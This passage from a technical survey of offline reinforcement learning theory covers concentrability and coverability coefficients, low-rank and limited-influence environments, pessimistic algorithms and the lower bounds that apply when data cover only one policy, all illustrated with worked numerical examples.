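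Foster and colleagues' problem becomes easy with this kind of data. It fits the assumptions with d = 2 when the two candidate functions are used as features. Every state after the start has a range of zero, so the method skips them all and averages the total reward that followed the risky action. If the behaviour policy takes the risky action with probability 1/2, 100 episodes contain about 50 risky choices, of which about 12 win in kind 1 and about 25 win in kind 2.

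The learner doesn't know which states have a small range, so it searches over skipping rules, each described by roughly Hd² numbers. It keeps the rules for which all plausible estimates nearly agree on the logged data. From the estimates for these rules, it picks the one with the highest predicted return. This is safe because every remaining estimate is close to the value of some real policy. Nobody knew how to do this search efficiently.

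*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) tightened the bound to C³H⁷d³/ε². For the coin-tossing log, where C = 4, the bound is still about 1.1 million episodes at ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also showed that C⁵H⁷d³/ε² episodes are enough to evaluate a given policy if the learner knows the behaviour policy. This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound for evaluation, because that bound assumes a realizable Q-function only for the target policy.

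*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) removed the search. Its algorithm works backwards from the last decision and solves one convex regression per step. It skips a state if the highest and lowest fitted action values there differ by less than 2W, where W is the error margin at that state. Otherwise, it uses the highest fitted value minus W in the targets for earlier steps.

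Suppose the fitted values are 7 and 3 and W is 1.5. The algorithm uses 5.5. The first action's true value is at least 5.5 and the second's is at most 4.5, so some random mixture of the two actions is worth exactly 5.5. The same holds at every state that the algorithm doesn't skip, and at skipped states the targets follow the behaviour policy. All the targets are therefore unbiased samples of the values of one real policy. By assumption, that policy's Q-function is linear, so the linear class contains the function that each regression estimates, and errors don't multiply from step to step.

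Zheng's algorithm runs in time polynomial in H, d, C and 1/ε. The number of episodes it needs is also polynomial in these quantities and grows as 1/ε² up to logarithms. Unlike fitted Q-iteration, Zheng's algorithm and the method of Tkachuk and colleagues need an upper bound on C as an input.

### Finding a good policy from whole episodes

These results don't settle policy optimization when the function class is assumed only to contain the optimal Q-function, the data consist of whole episodes and the all-policy coefficient is bounded. Jia, Sekhari and colleagues prove their exponential bound for policy evaluation and leave the extension to optimization open. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan list this case as impossible, but the theorem they cite, from *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026), doesn't apply. It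 assumes coverage of the optimal policy only, and the all-policy coefficient is infinite in its construction because the behaviour policy never takes two of the three final actions.

The same list cites Foster and colleagues for the case where a general, nonlinear class contains the Q-function of every policy. Their logs contain separate records rather than whole episodes, and their first problem becomes easy with whole episodes. Any class of m functions can be written as a linear class with m features, so the theorems for linear values also give a guarantee here. That guarantee is polynomial in m, while guarantees under completeness depend on m only through log m.

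## Which properties of the environment keep the coefficient small?

The coefficient stays small when no policy can concentrate its visits on states that are rare in the data. Noisy transitions can ensure this when the data are uniformly distributed. Transitions that depend on a few features, or actions that affect only a small part of the state, ensure only that some good data distribution exists. Lin and colleagues called for assumptions drawn from real applications to reduce the exponential growth in their bound, and these three properties are the main candidates.

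### Noise

If every transition density is at most K times the data density at every state, then the one-step coefficient is at most K, and therefore so is c(m) for every m ≥ 1.

Without noise, the halving map has c(m) = 2ᵐ under uniform data, which is about a million after 20 steps. Now let the next state be x/2 + u, where u is uniform between 0 and 1/2. From any x, the next state is uniform over an interval of length 1/2, so its density is 2 and c(m) is at most 2. It is exactly 2, because the point 1/2 lies in that interval for every x. With less noise, the limit is higher. If u ranges only from 0 to 0.001, c(m) roughly doubles at each step for about ten steps and then levels off near 1,000.

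Noise also gives a stronger guarantee. When only the discounted average C₂ is bounded, Munos and Szepesvári bound the loss averaged over the starting distribution. Under the noise condition, they bound the loss from every starting state, because a single move spreads the process over many states.

The value of K doesn't depend on the horizon, but it can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. If a state has 20 coordinates that each follow the noisy halving map independently, the transition density is 2²⁰, and c(m) is again about a million under uniform data. The condition also fails if any coordinate of a continuous state changes without noise. Munos and Szepesvári mention finance as a field where this could matter. Prices are noisy, but an account's holdings change by exactly the amount bought or sold. The condition is therefore most plausible for physical systems with a few coordinates,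 all noisy.

### Slow growth

A weaker condition is that the top Lyapunov exponent, λ = lim sup (1/m) log c(m), is below log(1/γ). Then c(m) can grow with m, but C₂ is still finite. If λ ≤ 0, C₂ is finite for every discount factor. Munos and Szepesvári call a finite C₂ a weak stability condition.

Fan and colleagues probably took the looser requirement that the exponent be finite from Munos and Szepesvári, who use the same wording to introduce their argument before deriving the threshold.

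The word "stability" can also mislead, because a system that is stable in the usual sense can have a large coefficient. Suppose the data are uniform. The halving map is very stable, since any two starting points come together, but it squeezes the probability into an ever smaller interval, so λ = log 2. Doubling the state and dropping the whole-number part gives a chaotic system, in which nearby points separate quickly. A uniform distribution stays uniform under this map, so c(m) = 1 and λ = 0.

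c(m) can grow slowly even in some environments that violate the noise condition. Suppose that at each step the state is redrawn uniformly with probability q and halved otherwise. The one-step coefficient is infinite because halving sends each state to a single point. But for q = 1/2, c(m) = 1 + m/2, and C₂ is about 100 at γ = 0.99. For q = 0.4, c(m) grows by about 20% a step, and C₂ is infinite for any γ above 5/6. Resets, such as replacing a worn-out machine, therefore keep C₂ small only if they happen often enough to offset the concentration between them.

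C₂ can be finite but still very large. If c(m) grew as e^√m, λ would be zero and C₂ would be finite for every γ, but C₂ would be about 3 × 10¹³ at γ = 0.99 and would grow exponentially with the effective horizon. A guarantee that is polynomial in the horizon needs a bound on the size of C₂, and λ doesn't provide one.

### Transitions that depend on a few features

A decision process has low rank if its transition probabilities factor through d features:

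P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are vectors of length d. For example, suppose the workshop operator sees 20 on-off sensors instead of the machine's condition. The readings are random, but each possible reading occurs in only one condition, sound or worn. There can be about a million observed states, but the next reading depends only on the probabilities of the two conditions, so d = 2.

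Jiang and Xie give a bound that goes back to Chen and Jiang. For any such process with A actions, some data distribution has an all-policy coefficient of at most dA, however many states there are. In the workshop with sensors, the bound is 4.

The proof starts with the distribution p of the state at some step under some policy. If φ̄ is the mean of φ at the previous step under that policy, then p(s′) = φ̄ · ψ(s′). All these distributions therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Choose d of them, p₁ to p_d, that span the largest possible volume, and write any other as

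p = w₁p₁ + … + w_d p_d.

Replacing pᵢ by p would multiply the volume by |wᵢ|. Since the volume is already as large as possible, no |wᵢ| exceeds 1. Hence

p(s) ≤ p₁(s) + … + p_d(s) = d · p̄(s),

where p̄ is the average of the chosen distributions. Such a set is known as a barycentric spanner. To collect the data, one would run each of the d corresponding policies equally often up to this step and then choose an action uniformly at random, which costs the factor of A.

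The factor of A is unavoidable in general. Even with d = 1, where actions do not affect the next state, a policy can choose any of the A actions in a given state, and no dataset can give every action more than a 1/A share of the data for that state.

Taking random actions at every step would be much worse, because the factors of A could multiply. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (Huang, Chen and Jiang, 2023) avoids this by choosing a new spanner for each step. The random action raises the ratio from d to dA, and the next spanner brings it back to d.

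Low rank also helps with Bellman completeness. If the expected reward is linear in φ, then so is the backup of any function f, because

Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of f(s′, a′) = φ(s, a) · Σ ψ(s′) max over a′ of f(s′, a′),

with both sums over s′. A learner that knows φ can therefore use linear functions, and each regression has a target that the class contains. This rules out the examples in which errors multiply because the class is only realizable.

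The assumption is plausible when a few hidden conditions drive many observations. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster et al., 2022) gives the example of an Atari game, where the screen has many pixels but a smaller state machine determines what happens. That state machine may still be large, since the console's 128 bytes of memory allow 2¹⁰²⁴ configurations. In Chen and Jiang's tree, every node has its own successors, so d is as large as the number of nodes and the bound doesn't help.

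### Actions with limited influence

In some problems, actions have little effect on the part of the state that is hardest to predict. For example, a small investor decides how many shares to hold but barely moves the share price. Liu and colleagues observed that exponential lower bounds rely on actions with strong effects on the future. They introduced an assumption, called action impact regularity, that actions have little effect on the hard-to-predict part of the state.

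Action impact regularity (AIR) applies to a state split into an endogenous part, such as the number of shares held, and an exogenous part, such as the price. The process is ε-AIR if changing the action changes the distribution of the next exogenous state by at most ε in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). This must hold in every exogenous state, because an adversary could otherwise put all the difficulty in a single exceptional state. The learner must also know the split, the reward function and an approximate model of the endogenous part.

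The FQI-AIR algorithm uses each logged change in the exogenous state to simulate what would have happened for every endogenous state and action. For example, it can use one day of recorded prices to compute the result of selling any number of shares from any holding. It then runs fitted Q-iteration on these simulated records.

In the simplest case, where ε = 0 and the model is exact, the exogenous state has the same distribution under every policy, and the simulated records spread evenly over the endogenous states and actions. The density ratio is therefore at most S·A, where S is the number of endogenous states and A is the number of actions. This bound holds whatever actions were logged, so the data need not be exploratory, even if the original log has an infinite coefficient.

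For N logged episodes, Liu and colleagues bound the loss, with probability 1 − δ, by

2VH(ε + ε′) + H(H + 1) √( S·A · [72V² ln(H|F|S·A/δ)/N + 2b] ).

V is the largest possible value, ε′ is the error of the endogenous model in total variation, |F| is the size of the function class, and b is the mean squared error from approximating backups within that class. The number of episodes needed for accuracy α grows as H⁴V²SA/α². The paper prints α instead of α², but an error that falls as 1/√N requires the square.

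The guarantee tolerates very little influence. Its first term exceeds V once ε + ε′ is above 1/(2H), which is 0.005 for 100 decisions.

Liu and colleagues tested FQI-AIR in two simulations with 100 decisions per episode: selling ten shares at a good price and managing a product's inventory. They used logs of 1 to 200 episodes from a random policy, a well-trained policy and a constant policy, with 30 runs each. In the share problem, the constant policy's log contained no sales. With ε = 0, FQI-AIR did better than ordinary fitted Q-iteration and three other offline methods on all three kinds of log. At ε = 0.8, where each sale had an 80% chance of lowering the price by 10%, all methods did much worse, but FQI-AIR still came first except in the inventory problem with data from the trained policy.

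The theorem can't explain these results. In the share problem, S = 11 and A = 6, so the bound would fall below V only with more than a trillion episodes, even if ε were 0. At ε = 0.8, the first term alone is 160V. Liu and colleagues point out that the price can react only when the agent sells, and an agent with ten shares can sell in at most ten of the 100 steps.

FQI-AIR had one large advantage in the comparison, because it knew the reward function and the endogenous dynamics while the other methods had to learn from the log. But Liu and colleagues tuned the other methods in the true environment and FQI-AIR only on logged data. FQI-AIR also beat the other methods in tests with historical bitcoin prices and a simulated hybrid car. In the car problem, a model-based method that knew the endogenous dynamics but didn't assume limited influence was only slightly worse when data were scarce. This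 suggests that much of the gain in that problem came from knowing the dynamics.

Liu and colleagues list other suitable problems, including charging an electric car, where the owner's decisions don't affect the electricity price. Medical treatment fits much less well, because its purpose is to change the patient's condition, which is also the part that is hard to model.

### Coverability

Low rank and limited influence both guarantee that a good data distribution exists. Xie and colleagues measure this directly with the coverability coefficient. It is the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data could achieve, with a separate distribution Dₕ for each step:

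C_cov = min over D₁, …, D_H of max over π, h, s, a of Prₕ(s, a | π) / Dₕ(s, a),

where Prₕ(s, a | π) is the probability that policy π is at the pair (s, a) at step h. Because the definition takes the minimum over all data distributions, C_cov depends only on the environment and the set of policies.

Xie and colleagues also prove a formula that doesn't mention data:

C_cov = max over h of Σ Rₕ(s, a), where Rₕ(s, a) = max over π of Prₕ(s, a | π),

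with the sum over all pairs. If the data have a coefficient of C, then Rₕ(s, a) ≤ C · Dₕ(s, a) for every pair, and adding these inequalities shows that the sum is at most C. Data in proportion to Rₕ achieve equality. Coverability is therefore small when policies mostly visit the same places.

In the three-day workshop, the largest sum is on day 3. Some policy is certain to have a sound machine that day, and the highest probability of a worn machine under any policy is 3/4. Each condition has two actions, so the sum is 2 × (1 + 3/4) = 3.5. The table compares this with other examples, which each have 20 decisions.

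| Environment | Coverability | Data | Coefficient of these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving map, one action | 1 | Uniform | 524,288 |
| Workshop, three days | 3.5 | The original operator's log | Infinite |
| Combination lock | 4 | Coin tosses from the start | 1,048,576 |
| Binary tree | 1,048,576 | Any | At least 1,048,576 |

Only the tree is inherently hard to cover. The exponential coefficients in the halving map and the lock come from the data. In the halving map, the process follows a single distribution at each step, and data from that distribution would have a coefficient of 1. The lock has two states at each step, so evenly spread data would have a coefficient of at most 4.

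*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that coverability is never greater than the all-policy coefficient of any data distribution. A noise bound limits that coefficient for states, so it also limits the coverability of states.

Adding irrelevant detail to the state doesn't increase coverability. Suppose the workshop's state also records the weather, which the operator can't influence and which doesn't affect the machine. A policy can link the machine's condition to the weather, for example by servicing the machine only when it rains. But whatever the weather, no policy can make a condition more likely than the best policy that ignores the weather. So the largest probability of each combination of weather and condition is the probability of that weather times the old maximum, and adding over all kinds of weather gives the same total as before. Xie and colleagues prove this in general,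 and also show that replacing hidden states with detailed observations that reveal them doesn't increase C_cov.

The formula also shows why actions must have very limited influence if the coefficient is to stay small over a long horizon. With two actions in an ε-AIR process, each step can multiply the sum of the largest probabilities over exogenous states by up to 1 + ε, so C_cov is at most 2S(1 + ε)ᴴ⁻¹. For H = 100, the factor (1 + ε)ᴴ⁻¹ is 2.7 at ε = 0.01 and about 12,500 at ε = 0.1. Some environments reach this rate of growth, such as one where each step adds a random digit to the exogenous state and the action shifts its probabilities by ε. Influence therefore has to shrink roughly as 1/H, which the FQI-AIR guarantee also requires.

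### Good data may exist without being in the log

A small coverability coefficient doesn't improve a bad dataset. The workshop operator never serviced a sound machine, so the log doesn't show what would have happened if he had, even if someone else could have collected better records. An offline guarantee depends on the concentration coefficient of the actual log, which the learner usually can't calculate.

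Coverability is more useful to a learner that can collect its own data. Xie and colleagues prove that an existing online algorithm, GOLF, finds a good policy without knowing which data distribution is best. In each episode, it follows the most optimistic value function that fits the data so far. If the function class is Bellman complete and the total reward is at most 1, the number of episodes it needs to get within α of the best return grows as H²C_cov/α², up to logarithms and the size of the class. For the 20-step lock, H²C_cov is only 1,600. They argue that when coverability is small, the learner can't keep reaching substantially new state distributions for long.

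Building a good dataset takes care even in a low-rank process. Huang and colleagues build one online, one step at a time, by estimating how often each policy visits each state and choosing a spanner from the estimates. The estimates have additive errors, but coverage depends on ratios, so a small error can make a rarely visited state look unvisited. Under a simple analysis, these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their algorithm keeps the growth polynomial, but it has to collect new episodes with policies it chooses.

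*Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) notes that if the transition probabilities are known, then for many kinds of environment a distribution with a low coefficient is easy to compute or even has an explicit formula. But there may be no policy that produces this distribution, so collecting data from it may require placing the system directly in chosen states.

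## Is it enough for the data to cover one good policy?

A pessimistic algorithm chooses the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its return. Covering one good policy is enough for such an algorithm if its function class contains the Q-function of every policy it compares and is Bellman complete for the good policy. For a given concentration coefficient, the number of records it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon, but the coefficient of a single policy can itself be exponential in the horizon.

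### One lucky record

Fitted Q-iteration needs the data to cover all policies because it returns whichever policy looks best, and a policy can look best because its value is overestimated in states and actions that the data hardly cover.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use slot-machine arms to show the problem in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Suppose 980 of 1,000 records come from an arm that always pays 0.5. The other 20 records come from 20 different arms, each of which pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of these 20 arms paid 1 on its only try. An algorithm that picks the arm with the highest average will then choose one that did, and lose an average of 0.25 per pull compared with the best arm. The coefficient for the best arm is only 1.02, but the all-policy coefficient is 1,000. A larger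 log doesn't rule out this failure. For any log of more than 500 records, there is a problem in which the best arm's coefficient is at most 1.1 and picking the highest average still loses a fixed amount.

A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them. With A arms and n(a) records of arm a, the penalty is

b(a) = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2n(a)) ),

which is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no true mean is below its penalised average. For δ = 0.001, an arm with one record has a penalty of 2.31, so even a lucky arm scores −1.31. The good arm has a penalty of 0.07 and scores 0.43, so the algorithm picks it.

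Let R(a) be the true mean of arm a, R⁻(a) its penalised average, a* the best arm and â the chosen one. The proof takes one line:

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*) ≤ 2b(a*).

The first step holds because R⁻(â) is a lower bound, and the second because â has the highest lower bound. The loss therefore depends only on how well the log covers the best arm, and in the example it is at most 0.15. The argument works for any comparison arm, so if the best arm is missing from the log, the algorithm still does nearly as well as the best of the arms that have plenty of records.

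Copying the most frequent arm would also have worked here. If the best arm supplies more than half the data, the error of this rule shrinks exponentially with the number of records, faster than the penalised rule's error can. But Rashidinejad and colleagues show that copying can fail once there are several states. With a coefficient of 1.5, the wrong action can be the most frequent in the log for half of the cases that matter, and copying then loses 0.5 however many records there are.

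### Penalties in finite problems

With several decisions, the algorithm subtracts the penalty in every backup:

Q(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′,

where r̂ and P̂ are averages from the log and V(s′) is the current value estimate for the next state. If the penalties are large enough, no estimated value exceeds the true value of the learned policy. Apart from the error of stopping early, the loss compared with any policy π is then at most

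[2/(1 − γ)] Σ dπ(s, a) b(s, a).

The sum contains only the comparison policy's occupancy, not the learned policy's occupancy, which caused the trouble for fitted Q-iteration. In the workshop, the original operator never serviced a sound machine, but this does no harm because the optimal policy never does so either. The relevant coefficient is the optimal policy's, which is 10.

For S states and rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the number of records needed to get within ε of the best return is of the order of SC/((1 − γ)⁵ε²), where C is now the coefficient of the optimal policy. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the power of the horizon by two and prove a matching lower bound. Ignoring logarithms, the results are:

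| Result | H decisions | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty based on the range of values | H⁶SC/ε² | SC/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) |
| Li and colleagues | H⁴SC/ε² | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Lower bound for any method | H⁴SC/ε² | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) |

A rough count explains the two extra powers of 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted case. The first algorithm splits the log into about 1/(1 − γ) parts, one for each round, which leaves (1 − γ)n records per round. Its penalties are set as if the next value could vary over its whole range of 1/(1 − γ), and they add up over 1/(1 − γ) steps. The loss is then about √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵n)). Li and colleagues remove one power by reusing all the records in every round, and the other by basing the penalty on the observed variance of the next value. These variances add up along an episode to roughly the variance of the return, which is at most 1/(1 − γ)², whereas the range-based bound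 on their sum is 1/(1 − γ)³.

For H = 20, the improvement from H⁶ to H⁴ is a factor of 400. Some earlier methods also reached H⁴, but one of them did so only once the log had about H⁹SC records, which is 512 billion times SC when H = 20. The bound of Li and colleagues holds for every accuracy ε up to H. In the three-day workshop, getting within 1 of the best return takes about 160,000 records by this formula, ignoring constants and logarithms.

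Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss is of order S/((1 − γ)⁴n) when nearly all the data come from the optimal policy, so that C is within about log(n)/((1 − γ)n) of 1. The loss falls as 1/n, as in pure imitation, instead of 1/√n.

### Lower bounds from a set of plausible functions

In a large state space, most state-action pairs never appear in the data, so a penalty based on counts is useless. One could instead subtract an error bound from each policy's estimated return, but Jiang and Xie point out that this bound contains C(π), which the learner doesn't know.

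Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by looking for the worst function that still fits the data. For a policy π and a function f in the class F, let f(s′, π) be the average of f over π's actions in s′. The estimated Bellman error is

Ê(f, π) = mean of [f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π)]² − min over g in F of mean of [g(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π)]²,

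where the means are over the log. The subtraction removes the variance of the targets, as in Bellman residual minimisation. The method keeps every f with Ê(f, π) ≤ ε₀, and calls this set the version space of π. The lowest return that any function in the set predicts for π is the policy's lower bound, J⁻(π). The algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound.

The log has no information about the value of servicing a sound workshop machine on day 1. If the function class is flexible enough, a function that gives this action a value of 0 fits the log as well as one that gives it the true value of 17. A policy that takes this action therefore has a lower bound of 0, so the algorithm doesn't choose it.

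Let Π be the set of policies under comparison and V the largest possible return. The threshold ε₀ is of the order of V² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n, and it doesn't depend on any coefficient. With probability 1 − δ, the result for every π in Π is, up to a constant,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [V/(1 − γ)] · √( C(π) log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

The proof has three steps:

1. The true Q-function of each policy is its own backup, so its estimated Bellman error is small and it stays in the version space. Therefore J⁻(π̂) ≤ J(π̂).
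2. The algorithm chose π̂ for its lower bound, so J⁻(π) ≤ J⁻(π̂). The loss J(π) − J(π̂) is then at most J(π) − J⁻(π), which involves only π.
3. Let f be the function that attains J⁻(π). The difference J(π) − J⁻(π) equals the average of T^π f − f under π's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. The root mean square of this error on the data is at most about √(2ε₀), and changing to π's occupancy multiplies it by at most √C(π).

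Jiang and Xie note that step 1 needs only realizability, meaning that the class contains the Q-function of every policy in Π. Completeness matters only in step 3, and only for the comparison policy. The refined coefficients that compare Bellman errors can also replace C(π) in that step. If the behaviour policy is in Π and the data follow its occupancy, its coefficient is 1, so the learned policy is never much worse than the behaviour policy.

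Xie and colleagues also handle policies that the data covers only partly. The bound then has a second term, which depends on how much of the policy's occupancy is uncovered and how much the functions in the version space disagree on that uncovered part. The algorithm doesn't have to identify the uncovered part, because only the proof separates it from the rest.

Checking every policy is impossible for large Π. A practical version starts with random actions and repeats two steps. It first finds a function that combines a low predicted return for the current policy with a small Bellman error, then shifts the policy towards actions with high values under this function. The bound on the loss falls only as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many records, compared with four times as many at a rate of n^(−1/2). For linear classes the rate is n^(−1/3).

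Many deep-learning methods use a simpler form of caution, penalising the learned policy when its action probabilities differ from the behaviour policy's. Jiang and Xie object that this limits only the ratio of the two probabilities for each action, not the product of these ratios over an episode. A penalty on the logarithm of the ratio is weak even for one action, because the logarithm of a very large ratio is still fairly small.

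### Replacing completeness with a density ratio

Completeness is a demanding assumption, and a second approach avoids it by learning how to reweight the data. For a policy π, let ρ(x) = dπ(x)/D(x) be the density ratio of a state-action pair x. Then

J(π) = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ D(x) ρ(x) r(x).

Estimating returns from this formula is called marginalized importance sampling. It weights single records instead of whole episodes, so in the problem with one state and two actions no weight exceeds 2. The learner doesn't know ρ, but it can look for it in a second function class. The true ratio must satisfy, for every function f,

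E under D of ρ(s, a) · [f(s, a) − γf(s′, π)] = (1 − γ) · E of f(s₁, π),

where s₁ is the first state of an episode. This equation says that the reweighted data have the occupancy of a policy that starts in the right place.

The same weights can test value functions. Averaging ρ · [f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π)] over the data gives the mean Bellman error of f under π's occupancy. The average contains no square, so random next states cancel out and there is no variance to subtract. Take the two-state example in which fitted Q-iteration diverged, with values w and 2w, γ = 0.95 and data split evenly. For episodes that start in the first state, ρ is 0.1 there and 1.9 in the second. The Bellman errors are −0.9w and 0.1w, so the weighted average is

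½ · 0.1 · (−0.9w) + ½ · 1.9 · 0.1w = 0.05w,

which is zero only for the correct answer, w = 0. The class is still not complete, but the test works anyway.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to find a good policy. Its method searches for the ratio ρ with the highest reweighted reward among those that satisfy the equation above, then computes the policy from that ρ. The data need to cover only one policy, and the two classes only need to contain the solutions of the problem being solved. To make the solution stable, the method subtracts α times a strongly convex function of ρ from the reweighted reward.

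This stability requires more data. Sampling error of order 1/√n in the objective can shift the best ρ by about n^(−1/4)/√α, while the penalty changes the result by about α. The two are equal at α = n^(−1/6), so the loss falls as n^(−1/6). Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ records, and halving the loss takes 64 times as many.

### When the class contains only optimal values

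The version-space theorem assumes that the class contains the Q-function of every policy under comparison. Deep Q-learning tries to learn only the optimal Q-function. In their 2026 paper on partial coverage, Liu and colleagues prove that completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are not enough in that setting.

In their problem, an episode starts with a choice between two actions. One pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. The slightly better action leads to a random state in group B, and the other to a random state in group A. Both groups are large, and nothing in the function class distinguishes them. The next step leads to one end state for group A and another for group B, where the final choice is between three actions:

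| | Action z | One of x and y | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state for group A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| End state for group B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The best final action is worth 1 in both cases, so every middle state has an optimal value of 1 and a class of only four functions is realizable and complete. The final action in the log is always z. The optimal policy chooses the action that leads to group B and then also takes z, and its coefficient is 2.

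The learner never sees x or y, so it can't tell which of them gives a reward of −2, and it should take z instead. It must then reach group B, because z is worth nothing after group A. To find the right first action, it can compare the two payoffs, which takes about 1/Δ² records. It can also look for a middle state that appears both as the result of a first action and with its own outcome, which takes about √S records if there are S states. For Δ = 0.001 and S = 10¹², both figures are about a million. With fewer records, the learner can only guess, and it loses about 0.5 on average, although the two first actions differ in immediate reward by only 0.001.

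Whole episodes make this version easy, since one episode shows where an action leads. But for an extended version, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes can be at least of the order of

min{ 2ᴴ, √S, 1/Δ² } / ε,

divided by a polynomial in H, with a constant coefficient for the optimal policy. So if the state space is large and Δ is small, the cost is exponential in the horizon even though the log covers the optimal policy well.

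This example does not contradict the positive results, because the function classes they require would have to be huge here. A policy that always ends with z gives middle states in group A a value of 0 and those in group B a value of 1. A class containing the Q-function of every policy therefore needs a different function for each way of dividing the states into groups. So does a class containing the optimal policy's density ratio, because that policy visits only group B. In both cases, the logarithm of the class size grows in proportion to S.

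Liu and colleagues separate the difficulty of estimating the optimal Q-function from that of deciding what to do when several candidates remain. Suppose two candidates fit the data. The first gives actions x and y values of 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. A common form of pessimism selects the candidate whose best action has the lowest value. This is the second candidate, so the method takes y, which loses 1 if the first candidate is right. Taking x loses at most 0.02 under either candidate. Liu and colleagues' algorithm chooses a mixture of policies with the smallest worst-case loss over all environments that fit a remaining candidate, and gives less weight to environments whose optimal policy the data cover poorly.

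This rule gives polynomial guarantees under extra conditions. If the best action in every state is better than the second-best by at least Δ, the number of records needed is polynomial in H, C(π*) and 1/Δ, and the learner doesn't need to know Δ. Another condition is an objective that penalizes departures from a reference policy. The number of records then grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in an earlier result. But if the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, the multiplier of the estimation error grows as H⁴/α² when the penalty's weight α is small. Each of these conditions works with either completeness or a class that contains the density ratio. Liu and colleagues also note that for linear classes, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are already known to be enough.

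### Learning the way back

When the objective is the long-run average reward, a policy's natural occupancy is its stationary distribution, which assigns zero probability to any state that the policy eventually leaves for good. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) prove in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that covering this distribution isn't enough for a guarantee that depends only on the target policy.

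Their example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none. Each has an action "stay", which always works, and an action "leave", which succeeds with probability 1/m in the good state and 1/T in the bad one. The best policy stays in the good state and leaves the bad one, so it eventually remains in the good state. Suppose that m = 10,000 and T = 100, and that the log has m records of each action in the good state and T records of each action in the bad one. In about 13% of such logs, no attempt to leave either state succeeds, so the two actions look identical in both states. A learner that guesses may then choose "leave" in the good state and "stay" in the bad one, which gives a long-run average reward of 0.

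With a discount factor of 0.99 and a start in the good state, the same mistake would hardly matter, because the chance of leaving within the effective horizon of 100 steps is about 1%. A learner could also hedge by choosing actions at random in the bad state, which would still return it to the good state in about 200 steps. The full proof rules out this strategy by adding many copies of "stay" in the bad state.

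The remedy requires only a limited amount of extra data. Let T_hit be the expected time the target policy needs to reach some central state from the worst starting point, which is 100 here. Zurek and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms, it is enough for the number of records of the target policy's action in each state to be T_hit² plus m times that state's stationary probability. The loss in average reward is then on the order of √(S · span/m), where the span is the difference in total reward between starting in the best and the worst state, also 100 here. Ignoring constants, reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 raises m from 20,000 to 2 million, but the extra requirement stays at 10,000 records per state.

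### The horizon inside the coefficient

None of these guarantees limits C(π*) itself. In the 20-step combination lock with coin-toss data, the optimal policy always takes the last correct action, where the density ratio is 2²⁰, so C(π*) is 1,048,576. The polynomial bound of Li and colleagues has C(π*) as a factor, so in this example it is exponential in H.

A better behaviour policy changes the number a great deal. If it takes the correct action with probability p at every step, the coefficient is p⁻ᴴ:

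| Chance of the correct action | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 38,000 |
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 169 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

For any fixed error rate, the coefficient still grows exponentially with H, but with a smaller base. To keep it bounded, the behaviour policy's error rate has to shrink roughly as 1/H.

A few perfect episodes are more useful than many nearly perfect ones. Suppose 1% of the episodes come from an expert who knows the code, and the actions in the rest are chosen by coin toss. The coefficient of the optimal policy is then at most 100 for any number of decisions. The all-policy coefficient for 20 decisions is still about a million, because only the random episodes take the wrong action at the last step. With data like this, a pessimistic algorithm has a guarantee that is polynomial rather than exponential in the number of decisions.

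With random data alone, a pessimistic learner is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well, but in the lock none of those policies earns any reward. If each correct action gave a reward of 1, the guarantee would be more useful, but each further unit of guaranteed reward would take about twice as many records, because the coefficient of a policy that gets k actions right and then stops is 2ᵏ⁺¹.

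The learner can't compute C(π*) to determine which case it is in. However, it can compute the lower bound J⁻(π̂) from the log alone, and this bound is valid whenever the class contains the Q-function of π̂. For a lock whose log never reaches the last states, the bound is about 0 if the class is flexible enough to give those states a value of 0.

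## What do experiments show about errors over long horizons?

Errors can grow with the horizon because the dataset rarely contains the states that matter, or because each regression takes its targets from the previous estimate. An experiment can separate these causes only by holding one fixed while changing the other. Few published experiments do this cleanly. Most change the amount of data, the network or the task instead.

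### The beer game

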